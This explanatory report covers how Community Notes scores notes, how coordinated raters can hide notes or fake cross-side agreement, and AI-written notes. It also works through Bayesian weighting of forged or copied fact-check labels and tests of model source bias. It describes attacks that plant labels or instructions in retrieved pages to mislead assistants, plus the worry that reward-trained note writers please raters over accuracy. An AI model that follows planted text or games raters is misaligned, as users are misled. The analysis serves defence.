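Suppose two notes compete under the barbecue post. One says that the notice carries an old council logo, and has a helpfulness of 0.45 and a viewpoint of 0.1. The other says that the council despises ordinary families, and has a helpfulness of 0.10 and a viewpoint of 0.8. For two raters whose generosity is zero, the model predicts these ratings (all the numbers except the mean are invented):

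| | Left-leaning rater (−0.5) | Right-leaning rater (+0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Note about the logo | 0.17 + 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.57 | 0.17 + 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.67 |
| Note about the council's attitude | 0.17 + 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.13 | 0.17 + 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.67 |

The right-leaning rater likes both notes equally. But a note needs a helpfulness of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5 to be published, and the second note meets neither requirement.

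Support from one side alone barely raises a note's score, because the viewpoint term can account for it. The estimation reinforces this by penalising large helpfulness values five times as heavily as large viewpoint values. A note gets a high score only if people who usually disagree both rate it well, so a shared political motive is a poor explanation for their ratings. The rule also makes cheating harder. Fake accounts can easily supply a majority, but *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) points out that faking agreement between opposing groups requires some knowledge of how those groups rate.

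The model represents disagreement between raters along only one dimension. Selvam and colleagues defend this on the practical grounds that a model with more dimensions might bridge differences in tone or humour instead of politics. But in a country divided by religion, language and caste as well as party, raters at both ends of the main axis could approve a note that misleads people about a minority.

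### Why sound notes can stay hidden

The penalty also pulls every note's score towards zero, and the pull is strongest when a note has few ratings. Laprevotte derives this formula:

score = r × k / (k + 8.97)

Here *k* is the number of ratings and *r* is the average residual. A residual is what remains of a rating after subtracting the overall mean, the rater's generosity and the viewpoint term. For example, a "helpful" rating counts as 1. If the mean is 0.17, the rater's generosity is 0.23 and the viewpoint term is zero, the model predicts 0.40 for a note of no particular merit, so the residual is 0.60.

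With an average residual of 0.6, ten ratings give a score of 0.6 × 10 / 18.97 = 0.32, and the note stays hidden. Eighteen equally good ratings give 0.6 × 18 / 26.97, which is just over 0.40. The number of ratings a note needs rises steeply as the average residual falls:

| Average residual | Ratings needed for a score of 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9 |
| 0.60 | 18 |
| 0.50 | 36 |
| 0.45 | 72 |
| 0.40 or less | No number is enough |

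This caution stops a few lucky or coordinated ratings from getting a note published, but it also means that a mildly supportive rating can lower a note's score. If the note with 18 ratings receives another "helpful" rating from a very generous rater, with a residual of only 0.3, its score drops to 0.397.

An unpublished note may therefore be sound but have too few ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that were waiting for more ratings and had met the other main conditions. About a third had an average residual above 0.40 and would have passed if they had received more ratings of the same quality. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

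Laprevotte also tested a different rule, which publishes a note if its ratings are stronger than those of several notes that X published earlier. This rule would have published 35,945 more notes. When X asked randomly chosen contributors to rate notes, 85.8% of their ratings of these additional notes were favourable, compared with 90.8% for the notes X published. Contributors therefore liked many unpublished notes almost as much as the published ones, though neither percentage measures accuracy.

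The worked example describes only the core model. Since late 2025, X has also used a second model to publish some notes with fewer ratings.

### How many notes appear, and how soon

About one note in ten is published. Selvam and colleagues counted 145,000 "helpful" notes among 1.85 million in X's data up to January 2025, or 7.9%. Laprevotte reports 91,670 out of 857,256, or 10.7%, for notes written between November 2025 and August 2026.

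Some unpublished notes are not missed corrections, because the posts they address were classified as not misleading. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) set aside 268,000 notes on such posts, more than a quarter of the English notes collected. But coverage is also poor when researchers count posts instead of notes. Laprevotte cites a study by De and colleagues in which 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never displayed one.

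Published figures for the average delay include 15.5 hours and 26 hours. The 15.5-hour figure comes from a 2024 study by Renault and colleagues, which Borenstein and colleagues cite. Laprevotte credits the 26-hour figure to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), but that paper takes it from an earlier study of notes written between January 2021 and January 2025. With either delay, most people who see a misleading post see it without the note.

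Professional fact-checkers can be even slower. Laprevotte cites research on the 2022 American midterm elections, which found that the median fact check appeared four days after a false story began to spread. However, Augenstein and colleagues cite a study in which the crowd was faster than the experts in fewer than 6% of cases.

A published note's status can still change until two weeks after the note was written, so a saved copy of a page may include a note that X has since withdrawn.

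### Accuracy and dependence on fact-checkers

The best-known accuracy figure comes from Matthew Allen and colleagues' 2024 *JAMA* study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines. Laprevotte reports that medical professionals judged 98% of the notes accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) gives 97% for the same study, so the two figures are probably roundings of one result. The result is very good, but vaccines are a subject with plenty of authoritative sources, so it does not establish that notes written the same afternoon as a battle or a vote count are equally accurate.

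Evidence on a wider range of subjects comes from comparing notes with the work of professional fact-checkers. According to Laprevotte, a 2022 study by Saeed and colleagues found that notes and fact-checkers agreed far more often than they disagreed. The study dates from the programme's early days, when it was called Birdwatch, and the note writers may have relied on the fact-checkers they agreed with.

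Borenstein and colleagues measured how often notes link to fact-checkers' work. They extracted the links from 664,000 English notes on misleading posts and sorted them into 13 categories, using lists of known sites first and a language model for the rest. At least 5% of the notes linked to a fact-checker, with a share of 7% among "helpful" notes and 1% among "not helpful" ones. An earlier study found only 1.2%, possibly because it used a shorter list of fact-checking organisations and counted newspapers' fact-checking sections as news.

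They conclude that successful community moderation relies heavily on professional fact-checking. The 7% share is weak support for "heavily", although it leaves out writers who read a fact check but linked to its sources instead. The evidence is stronger for posts about conspiracy theories and other long-running false stories. Notes on those posts were about twice as likely to cite fact-checkers, presumably because a whole conspiracy theory is hard to refute in a short note. If fact-checking organisations close, the quality of notes on these subjects will probably decline most.

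Raters disagree about whether fact-checkers are good sources. Notes that cited fact-checkers were more likely to be praised for good sources and also more likely to be criticised for missing or unreliable ones.

### Biased and dishonest raters

Nobody knows which notes on the real platform deserve to be published, so Truong and colleagues created 20,000 artificial notes with known helpfulness, had 10,750 simulated raters assess them, and ran X's published code on the ratings. Even with honest, unpolarised raters, the algorithm failed to publish roughly 30 to 40% of the notes that deserved publication. A similar share of the notes it did publish did not deserve publication, though most of these were near misses. When the notes themselves were highly polarised, almost 80% of the published ones did not deserve publication.

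The researchers then added raters who marked down good notes only when those notes came from one side. When these made up about 20% of all raters, the algorithm hid every targeted note and treated the other side's notes as before. A share of between 5% and 19% was enough to hide 90% of the targeted notes, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and which notes they chose to rate. X's software removes raters who disagree too often with the final outcomes, but a large enough group escapes this filter because its own ratings help to determine those outcomes.

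The X data behind the simulation included 1.15 million raters, so five per cent of them would be more than 57,000 accounts. Hiding one particular note takes far fewer. In Laprevotte's simulations, a single hostile rating from an established account was enough to hide 24% of published notes, and five were enough to hide 66%. Many notes are easy to hide because they only just pass, with a median score of 0.416 in Laprevotte's reconstruction of the core model. Getting a hidden note published was much harder, and five accounts succeeded with only 4% of their targets. These simulations left out several of X's other safeguards, so the real percentages are probably lower.

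A group can also try to get a bad note published by feigning agreement between accounts that appear to hold opposing views. Selvam and colleagues, most of whom work on Community Notes at X, tested this on past data. Fewer than ten extra ratings could push up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores over the publication threshold, but could not do so for any note that started with a clearly negative score.

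That result also applies only to the core model. X looks for accounts that rate suspiciously alike, checks scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. In response to the study, it added another check, which recalculates the score using only ratings that X requested. If the two scores differ too much, the note stays hidden. An attacker can't easily get chosen as one of the people X asks, but nobody has published a measurement of how many attempts this check stops.

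People try to influence notes. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to the publication's report on a "pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes".

### Notes written by AI

According to Laprevotte, X authorised AI note writers in July 2025. Miller and colleagues, who work on the programme at X, report that it admitted the first on 2 September. Human contributors still rate every note, but by June 2026 X's own AI writer was writing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones. DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X runs the six AI accounts that dominate the programme.

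X's AI note writer starts with posts that users have questioned or asked for a note on. One model predicts which of these posts are likely to get a published note. Two versions of Grok, the company's language model, then research the post and draft notes, and other models reject weak drafts. After submission, the system checks the notes' ratings every minute and deletes poorly rated ones.

One of the two Grok versions had extra training on which notes people had found helpful. This training rewards notes that raters like, which may not always be accurate. There is no evidence that the model has learned to mislead raters, but Miller and colleagues report approval, speed and the use of raters' time, and do not measure accuracy. The vaccine study doesn't cover the accuracy of AI-written notes either, because it appeared before X allowed AI writers.

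Li and Bakker, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically central raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher. This advantage was smaller among raters nearer either political extreme, especially on the right. X still published only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI notes usually arrived later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, so the scoring algorithm's pull towards zero lowered their scores more.

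Raters preferred the AI notes mainly for their sources and neutral tone, but did not find them more accurate. Among ratings that were at least partly unfavourable, raters marked the note as incorrect in 24.0% of those for AI notes and 22.6% of those for human notes, a difference that could easily be chance. They also called the AI notes unnecessary more often (36.6% against 25.7%). In many of those cases, the AI writer had taken a joke, satire or an opinion literally. For example, it might respond to the humour site's article about £200 fines for grilling sausages by explaining that the council has introduced no fines.

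An assistant that reads a Community Note may therefore be reading text written by another language model. X marks AI-written notes on the rating form and the note's own page, but the text an assistant retrieves may not include that mark. If the assistant is Grok, the note may repeat Grok's own mistake, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that either is right.

### Meta's programme

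Meta announced its version of Community Notes in January 2025 and uses it in the United States on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Later that year, Truong and colleagues reported that about 6% of proposed notes were published. Meta has not released the data outsiders would need to check this figure or measure the notes' accuracy.

The fullest assessment is the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a March 2026 opinion from the body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Meta had asked which countries it should leave out of the expansion. The Board did not evaluate how well notes work in the United States, and Meta gave it figures on publication and delay only in confidence. The Board still had "serious doubts" that notes could deal with harmful misinformation, because few are published and they appear late. It advised against introducing them in countries in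 crisis or with a history of large disinformation networks.

Laprevotte attributes similar conclusions about delay and manipulation to Meta. But the Board's summary presents these concerns as the Board's own, and Meta's reply was more positive. In *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, Meta agreed to consider the Board's criteria and continued to discuss expansion, but included no figures on accuracy, coverage or speed.

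### What "helpful" certifies

A note gets "Helpful" status when enough contributors who usually disagree find it useful and it passes X's other checks. Raters can mark a note as incorrect, and X takes those marks into account. But raters also reward clear writing and a neutral tone, and nobody has to open the links before voting. According to the Board, the system rests on the assumption that "consensus signals can reliably approximate accuracy". The vaccine study suggests that this can work very well where good sources are easy to find.

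Community Notes works less well where the facts are clear but politically unwelcome. Augenstein and colleagues note that raters rarely agree on contested political subjects, so a correct note about a disputed election may never appear. A note rated "Not helpful" isn't necessarily false, because raters also reject accurate notes that nobody needed.

The status also applies only to what the note says. Raters who approve the note about the old logo have not judged whether the council has banned barbecues.

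## How much a label should change an answer

When an assistant finds a "false" label on a claim, how much less it should believe the claim depends on how doubtful the claim already was and how much more often such labels appear on false claims than on true ones. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, combines these two factors.

### Odds and the likelihood ratio

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds that a claim is false are the chance that it is false divided by the chance that it is true, so a 30% chance gives odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. To turn odds back into a chance, divide them by one plus themselves. In this form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

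odds after the label = odds before the label × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how often the label appears on false claims divided by how often it appears on true ones.

Suppose 30% of claims like the one about the barbecue ban are false, and a "false" label appears on 90% of false claims and 5% of true ones. These figures and the others in the worked examples below are illustrative.

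likelihood ratio = 0.90 / 0.05 = 18

odds after the label = 0.43 × 18 = 7.7

chance that the claim is false = 7.7 / 8.7 = 89%

Counting claims gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 claims, 300 are false, and 270 of those have the label. Of the 700 true claims, 35 have it. So 270 of the 305 labelled claims, or 89%, are false.

The earlier comparison of suspicious claims with ordinary web pages showed that a model's initial estimate of whether a claim is true matters as much as the label. That estimate has to come from other evidence, such as how plausible the claim is, what other pages report and how the site is rated.

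A ratio of 1 means that a label appears equally often on true and false claims, so it should change nothing. "Half true" verdicts may have a ratio close to 1, because fact-checkers use them so inconsistently. A "true" verdict has a ratio below 1 and lowers the chance that the claim is false.

Nobody has measured the ratio for most real labels, since studies of fact-checkers mainly report how often the fact-checkers agree. But a rough estimate is still useful. If the real ratio in this example were 6 or 54 instead of 18, the chance would be 72% or 96%, both far from the initial 30%.

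### Allowing for forgery

The calculation so far assumes that a fact-checker issued the label. Suppose instead that an attacker controls the labels in 20% of cases and marks every claim in those cases "false". The fact-checker's labels still appear in the other 80%.

share of false claims with the label = 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.92

share of true claims with the label = 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24

likelihood ratio = 0.92 / 0.24 = 3.8

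The odds after the label are now 0.43 × 3.8, or about 1.6, so the chance that the claim is false is 62%. Nearly all the damage comes from the true claims, because the share of them labeled "false" has risen from 5% to 24%. An attack on 20% of cases produces 200 of the 444 "false" labels that a model would see on 1,000 claims.

In the cases they control, an attacker who wants to discredit accurate reporting would do better to label every true claim "false" and leave every false claim unlabeled, even if a fact-checker would have labeled it.

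share of false claims with the label = 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

share of true claims with the label = 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24

likelihood ratio = 0.72 / 0.24 = 3

The chance that a labelled claim is false drops to 56%. As the attacker's share of cases, *a*, grows, the label eventually becomes equally common on true and false claims:

0.90 × (1 − a) = a + 0.05 × (1 − a)

0.85 = 1.85a

a = 0.46

Above about 46%, a "false" label is more common on true claims than on false ones, so it should make the model less inclined to think the claim is false.

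| Share of cases the attacker controls | Attacker labels every claim: ratio | Chance the claim is false | Attacker labels only true claims: ratio | Chance the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 | 89% | 18 | 89% |
| 5% | 9.3 | 80% | 8.8 | 79% |
| 10% | 6.3 | 73% | 5.6 | 71% |
| 20% | 3.8 | 62% | 3.0 | 56% |
| 46% | 1.9 | 45% | 1.0 | 30% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 40% | 0.6 | 20% |

An attacker who labels everything can make the label worthless but can't reverse its meaning, because true and false claims get the same treatment.

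The 46% threshold also assumes that the attacker can keep genuine labels off false claims. A page's owner can keep them off that page, but can't delete the article on the fact-checker's own site. If the attacker can only add labels, the ratio at 20% is 0.90 / 0.24, or 3.75, and the threshold rises to 89%. A model that looks for the verdict on the fact-checker's site is therefore much harder to mislead.

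Forgery also limits what a better fact-checker can achieve. If an attacker puts the label on 20% of true claims, the ratio can't exceed 1 / 0.20, or 5, even if the fact-checker never makes a mistake. At that ratio, a labeled claim has a 68% chance of being false. Keeping the original fact-checker and halving the forgery to 10% raises the chance to 73%, so in this example confirming who issued a label helps more than finding a more accurate issuer.

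The forgery rate is hard to estimate from past data because it depends on how much assistants defer to badges. The more they defer, the more an attacker gains by faking one. The rate also depends on where the label appears. It should be close to zero for a verdict on a fact-checker's own website and much higher for the words "fact-checked: false" in an anonymous post, so using one ratio for both would give the verdict too little weight and the post's label too much.

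### Labels that copy one another

If two fact-checkers who worked separately both label a claim "false", that justifies multiplying the odds that it is false by 18 twice, or by 324 in total. The chance that the claim is false is then above 99%. This is valid only if the fact-checkers' mistakes are independent, meaning that if one wrongly labels a true claim "false", the other is no more likely to do the same.

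If the second fact-checker just repeated the first one's verdict, the chance that the claim is false stays at 89%. Many real cases fall between copying and full independence. Suppose the second fact-checker copies the first half of the time and otherwise investigates independently. After a first "false" label, the second fact-checker will also label 95% of false claims "false" (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.90), along with 52.5% of true ones (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05). The second label's ratio is therefore 0.95 / 0.525, or 1.8, which raises the chance only from 89% to 93%.

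Credibility labels often draw on earlier fact-checks. PolitiFact's article about the rapper DMX cited Snopes, and some Community Notes link to fact-checkers. An assistant that retrieves ten Facebook posts labeled with the same fact-check has found only one investigation. It should count investigations rather than labels, and consider whether they rest on different evidence. When two fact-checkers agree about a council notice, their agreement is stronger evidence if one read the council's minutes and the other examined the notice's logo than if both phoned the same press officer.

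The attacker who labels everything may also be able to fake two issuers as easily as one. Two matching labels would then give a ratio of only 4.2 and a 64% chance that the claim is false, compared with 62% for one label. A third matching label would lower the chance slightly, to 63%, because forged labels always agree, while honest fact-checkers who each miss one false claim in ten sometimes don't.

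### Outdated labels and labels about something else

A label can be genuine and accurate without bearing on the user's question. In that case the model should fall back on what it would have believed without the label. If *r* is the chance that the label is relevant, then:

chance that the claim is false = r × 89% + (1 − r) × 30%

With *r* at 50%, the result is 59%.

A verdict's age is one reason for a low *r*. A fact-checker might correctly rate the barbecue ban "false" in May, and the council might vote for a ban in July. A verdict that a flood photograph dates from 2011 will hardly go out of date, but a verdict on unsettled science can do so quickly, as happened with PolitiFact's withdrawn article on the origin of Covid-19. The model should compare the verdict's date with the date the user is asking about. If it finds that the council has since voted, the formula no longer applies, and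 the newer evidence should decide the answer.

The same formula works when a model can't tell what a label covers. If "false" appears near the top of the extracted text of the neighbourhood post, *r* is the chance that it applies to the sentence about the smoke consultation and not just to the photograph. A label that covers only the photograph is still some evidence about the sentence, because people who share fake notices may be careless about other things. If fake photographs were twice as common beside false sentences as beside true ones, the chance that the sentence is false would rise from 30% to 46%. That would be a reason to look for the council's own announcement, but not to dismiss the sentence.

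For the satire tag on the article about grilling sausages, *r* is close to 1 for the £200 fines and close to 0 for the smoke consultation.

### Missing labels

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found in *The Implied Truth Effect* that when some false headlines had warnings, people judged the headlines without warnings to be more accurate. According to MIT News, they ran two online experiments with 6,739 US residents, who saw true and false headlines laid out as on Facebook. The false ones came from Snopes.

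The participants' inference had some basis. Suppose fact-checkers examine 200 of the 1,000 claims, chosen without regard to whether they are true. They will correctly label 54 of the 60 false claims they examine and wrongly label seven of the 140 true ones. That leaves 939 unlabelled claims, of which 246 are false, so a missing label should reduce the chance that a claim is false from 30% to 26%. The chance would fall to 4% if the fact-checkers had examined all 1,000 claims, but it is a mistake to draw that conclusion when they examined only 200.

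The labels that do appear are just as reliable when coverage is low. In this example, 54 of the 61 labelled claims are false, the same 89% as before.

Putting "verified" tags on true stories removed the effect in the experiments. In the worked example, 139 claims would get such tags, only six of them false. The remaining 800 claims would have no label because they were unchecked, and 30% of them would be false, so the absence of a label would no longer be evidence of whether a claim is true.

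A missing label is even weaker evidence for a language model, because text extraction removes some labels. If extraction removed half of them, the 26% would become 28%. The experiments tested people, and a model might not make the same mistake. But a developer who adds warnings to a few retrieved pages could avoid the problem by marking the others "not checked".

### Adopting the label's conclusion

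Bayes' rule gives a degree of belief, but an assistant also has to decide what to write. The simplest policy is to adopt the label's conclusion, so that the assistant calls a claim false whenever it is labeled "false".

The best argument for adopting the verdict is that fact-checkers can do things that a model reading retrieved pages can't, such as phoning the council or tracing the notice to the person who made it. Adopting the verdict is also easy and predictable, and in the example above, with a ratio of 18, the verdict would be right about nine times in ten.

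*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) shows how much a correct warning can help. Nineteen models had to decide whether a retrieved document belonged in a summary for the user. The document was misleading in all 60 invented scenarios, which included fake charities, financial scams and useless products. The models saw it alone, with a one-sentence fact check that refuted it, with a critical background check on its source, or with both. The fact check resembles a verdict and the background check resembles a site rating, although the researcher wrote both for the test. The averages below are calculated from the results for each model.

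| What the model saw with the document | Average share of misleading documents passed on | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88% | 62% to 98% |
| Fact check | 39% | 3% to 77% |
| Source warning | 15% | 0% to 50% |
| Both | 5% | 0% to 32% |

The source warning worked better on average than the direct refutation, even though it contained less information about the particular claim. This may be because whether something is a scam depends heavily on the seller's honesty.

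However, the experiment can't show that models should adopt every label. All the warnings were correct and all the documents were misleading, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. Llama 3.1 8B, which relayed only 3% of documents after a fact check, may have been cautious in general rather than good at using fact checks. The models tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, are also old.

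The main objection to adoption is that it treats an 89% chance and a 56% chance alike. An attacker who can add one word to a page then controls the whole answer. Adoption also ignores the cost of being wrong. Let *D* be the cost of dismissing a true claim and *R* the cost of repeating a false one. Dismissing the claim is the better choice only if the chance that it is false is greater than:

D / (D + R)

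If wrongly dismissing a claim is twice as bad as wrongly repeating it, a model should dismiss the claim only when the probability that it is false exceeds 67%. A "false" label that is certainly genuine puts that probability at 89%, which is high enough, but a label with a 20% forgery rate leaves it below the threshold. For a warning that the tap water is contaminated, wrongly dismissing the claim might be 20 times worse than wrongly repeating it. The threshold would then be 95%, so even a genuine "false" label would not justify telling people to ignore the warning.

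### Judging the evidence afresh

A model could instead ignore the label and check the claim directly. Forged badges would then not affect its answer, and it would not repeat a fact-checker's mistake. It could also find details that a one-word label leaves out, such as the old logo on the council notice.

Schlichtkrull proposes a five-step version of this. The assistant picks out the claims worth checking, retrieves evidence, assesses the sources, decides whether to believe each claim, and explains the decision to the user. The first step limits the number of searches, since each one takes time and money. The later steps rely on outside evidence because a false document can be as well written as a true one.

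The proposal still makes some use of labels. False claims often recur, so Schlichtkrull recommends searching a database of earlier fact checks. Researchers who build automatic fact-checkers usually regard that as cheating, because no fact check exists when a claim first appears, but an assistant has no reason to avoid it. If the assistant's evidence comes from a fact-checker's article, though, its agreement with that article is not independent confirmation.

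Whether fresh investigation is more reliable than the label depends on how well the model investigates. According to the paper, the best automatic systems in 2024 judged 60 to 65% of real-world claims correctly. Models have improved greatly since then, so the gap between them and professional fact-checkers is probably smaller now.

Better reasoning won't help if the evidence is missing or corrupted. After an earthquake, a user may want to donate to a new charity before anyone has written about it. Charity scams were the hardest category in the experiment, and models without a warning relayed 99.5% of them to users. Attackers can also plant false evidence in the sources an assistant searches. And when a search finds nothing, a model that ignores labels keeps its initial estimate of 30%, even though the label should have raised it to 89%.

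### Reporting the label with its source and reasons

Under a third policy, the assistant tells the user who issued the label, what it covers and the reason for it. For the barbecue question, it might write: "A fact-checker rated the photograph false in May because the notice in it has a logo the council dropped in 2019. The council's website doesn't mention a ban." The user can see what the verdict covers, when it was made and the reasoning behind it. The assistant's report of the verdict is accurate even if the verdict is mistaken.

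Schlichtkrull cites advice that human experts should present evidence about how reliable their sources are and explain any disagreements between those sources. The paper also cites research in which explanations made people less likely to rely too heavily on AI, provided the explanations were easy to understand.

Under this policy, a forged label can lead the assistant to attribute a verdict to a fact-checker that never issued it. That attribution is false, and it helps the forger misuse a real organisation's name. Until the assistant has confirmed who issued the label, it can report only that the page displays a label with that organisation's name on it.

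An assistant can also use attribution to avoid the question. Someone who asks whether barbecues are banned wants to know how likely a ban is, and "one fact-checker disputes this" is consistent with either a 95% or a 40% chance. The neutral wording may even make a baseless claim look like one side of a debate. And an assistant that acts for a user can't always leave the decision to them, because it may have to decide whether to make a payment.

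Attribution still seems the best default for written answers because it does the least harm when a label turns out to be outdated or about something else. The answer also needs a plain judgment, such as "almost certainly false" or "probably false, but I couldn't confirm who issued this label", and choosing between them requires the same estimate of the ratio. Adopting the label's verdict is reasonable for routine questions when the issuer is confirmed and the verdict is recent and addresses exactly the right claim. A fresh investigation is worthwhile when a mistake would be serious or the label's origin is in doubt.

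### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives web pages and other tool outputs "no authority" by default. A model must treat any instructions in them as information, unless someone with authority, such as the developer, has told it to follow them.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the order of authority "fundamentally unchanged". OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties as one of the three main sources of risk.

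The rule about authority determines whose instructions a model should follow, not what it should believe. Schlichtkrull gives the example of a website that sells airline tickets. "Ignore my competitors, even if they are cheaper" is an instruction, so the rule covers it. A promise to refund 90% of the price after three days contains no instruction, but if it is a lie, it can mislead a model just as badly. Like that promise, a "false" label on a page is a statement, not an instruction.

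One example in the 2025 version is close to a forged label. A spam filter has to assess a comment that promotes a cryptocurrency and includes a message telling language models that it is "definitely not spam". OpenAI wants the model to classify the comment as spam anyway. This case is easy because the assurance comes from the comment itself. It would be harder if the comment included a claim that a named fact-checker had approved it.

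The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec also includes guidance on using context, including tool results, past conversations and files. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, models should not use context "merely because it is available" but should weigh its usefulness against risks, such as that it is outdated or could be misread. For labels, those risks would include outdated verdicts and mistakes about what a label covers. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent that automatically pays bills stops to ask the user when the bank details have changed. An agent could do the same when it finds a warning label on a payee's website and can't tell who issued it.

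The 2025 version also advises developers to give models enough information to judge how trustworthy each tool is. A developer who licenses site ratings could therefore explain in its instructions to the model where the ratings come from and how much weight they deserve. A rating that a page displays about itself would not have the developer's backing.

Anthropic relies less on rules than OpenAI does. Most of *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes factors and priorities for its model, Claude, to weigh when making "holistic judgments". Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out suitable rules for itself. The company uses the document in training and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave. Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks the latest Model Spec has widened the gap.

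Anthropic's approach suggests that Claude should consider the issuer, the evidence and the stakes each time it weighs a credibility label. This flexibility is useful because the right weight varies so much, but it makes Claude's response to a given label harder for outsiders to predict. OpenAI's rule about authority is easier to test, but a model could follow it perfectly and still believe every forged verdict it read. Both approaches still require evidence about how often a particular issuer is wrong and how often attackers fake its labels, because those rates determine whether the ratio is 18 or 3.

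## How language models treat source labels now

The most direct test of how much models defer to credibility labels would compare their answers when given the same retrieved page with and without a real verdict or Community Note. No published study appears to have done this. Schlichtkrull's experiment came close, but the researcher wrote the fact checks for the experiment, and all of them were correct.

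Two projects have used real verdicts or notes for other purposes. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested how well 15 models could predict PolitiFact's ratings of political claims from the claim and the speaker's name alone, with web search, or with curated evidence. As the title indicates, the models were reliable only with curated evidence. But the goal was to match PolitiFact, so the test can't distinguish well-judged deference from copying. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025) is a dataset for judging whether a note is helpful, not whether it changes a model's answer.

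Most of the evidence therefore concerns related cues, such as a source's name, a newspaper's logo or a general warning. These results may not apply to credibility labels, because a newspaper's name is a reason to trust or doubt everything it prints, while a third party's verdict covers one claim.

### Conflicting facts from different sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) measured how a source's name affects which of two contradictory facts a model chooses. They started with 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities, so that no model could have learned the right answer. They changed one detail at a time to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions. One pair might give different nationalities for a woman called Sarah Kim. The model was given both descriptions as tables and had to choose answer A or B.

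The researchers tested 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model saw every pair without sources and again with an invented source for each table. The sources were government agencies, newspapers, social media users and named individuals. The preference for the source of answer A is:

SP = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

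Suppose a model gives A a 50% probability when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 62% when A is attributed to a civil registry and B to a social media user, the model's preference for the registry is 12 percentage points. Subtracting the original 50% removes any preference for A unrelated to its source. The researchers also swapped the order of the tables, because models often favour one position.

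All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available". The overall ranking put government first, then newspapers, then individuals, and 11 models placed both types of institution above both types of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

This order is reasonable for many questions. On whether barbecues are banned, for example, a council's website should count for more than a neighbourhood post. But Schuster and colleagues stress that no ranking is right in every context, since lobbyists can capture institutions and marginalised individuals are sometimes more credible than institutions.

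The ranking also gives little information about the size of the preferences. In Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, a government source moved the answer by an average of 29.6 points when the other table had no source, but by only 3.4 points when the other table came from a social media user. For a model that starts at 50%, a 3.4-point shift corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.15, so Gemma treated the government source as only slightly better evidence than the social media user.

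When neither table had a source, nothing in the prompt could settle the question. Yet when the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%. Adding sources made only a small difference for most models.

Models' stated preferences did not reliably predict their choices. Schuster and colleagues asked each model directly which of two sources was more credible, for 15 kinds of comparison and 195 cases in all. In 139 cases, the stated preference matched the direction of the model's behaviour but was significantly stronger. In 38, it went in the opposite direction. For instance, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favoured facts from younger people but rated older people as more credible when asked. A developer who wants to know how a model will use a fact-checker's verdicts should therefore test it on verdicts instead of asking how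 much it trusts fact-checkers.

### Repetition

Simply repeating a fact could reverse the ranking. Schuster and colleagues paired one table from a government agency with a conflicting fact from social media, and presented the social media fact in three ways.

| Social media side | Average change in preference | Favoured side |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points | Social media, in all models |
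| One table that names both users | 6.2 points | Government |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media, in all models |

The first two rows contain the same evidence because two users support the fact in each. The third row contains less evidence, but its effect was almost as large as that of the first. Most of the change therefore came from the text appearing twice rather than from the number of users supporting the fact.

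The same weakness could affect credibility labels. If an assistant retrieves ten posts that display one fact-checker's verdict, the repeated word "false" might outweigh a council's single announcement. Copies of a hoax could also outweigh the one page with a correction. Nobody seems to have tested repeated labels, though.

Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. Extra training worked much better, though the researchers tried it on only one small model.

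These experiments were artificial in several ways. The models had to choose an answer without reasoning step by step, and the two facts were always equally plausible. Real search systems usually remove exact duplicates, although they may miss a reworded copy. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, so current assistants may handle repetition better.

### Authorship labels

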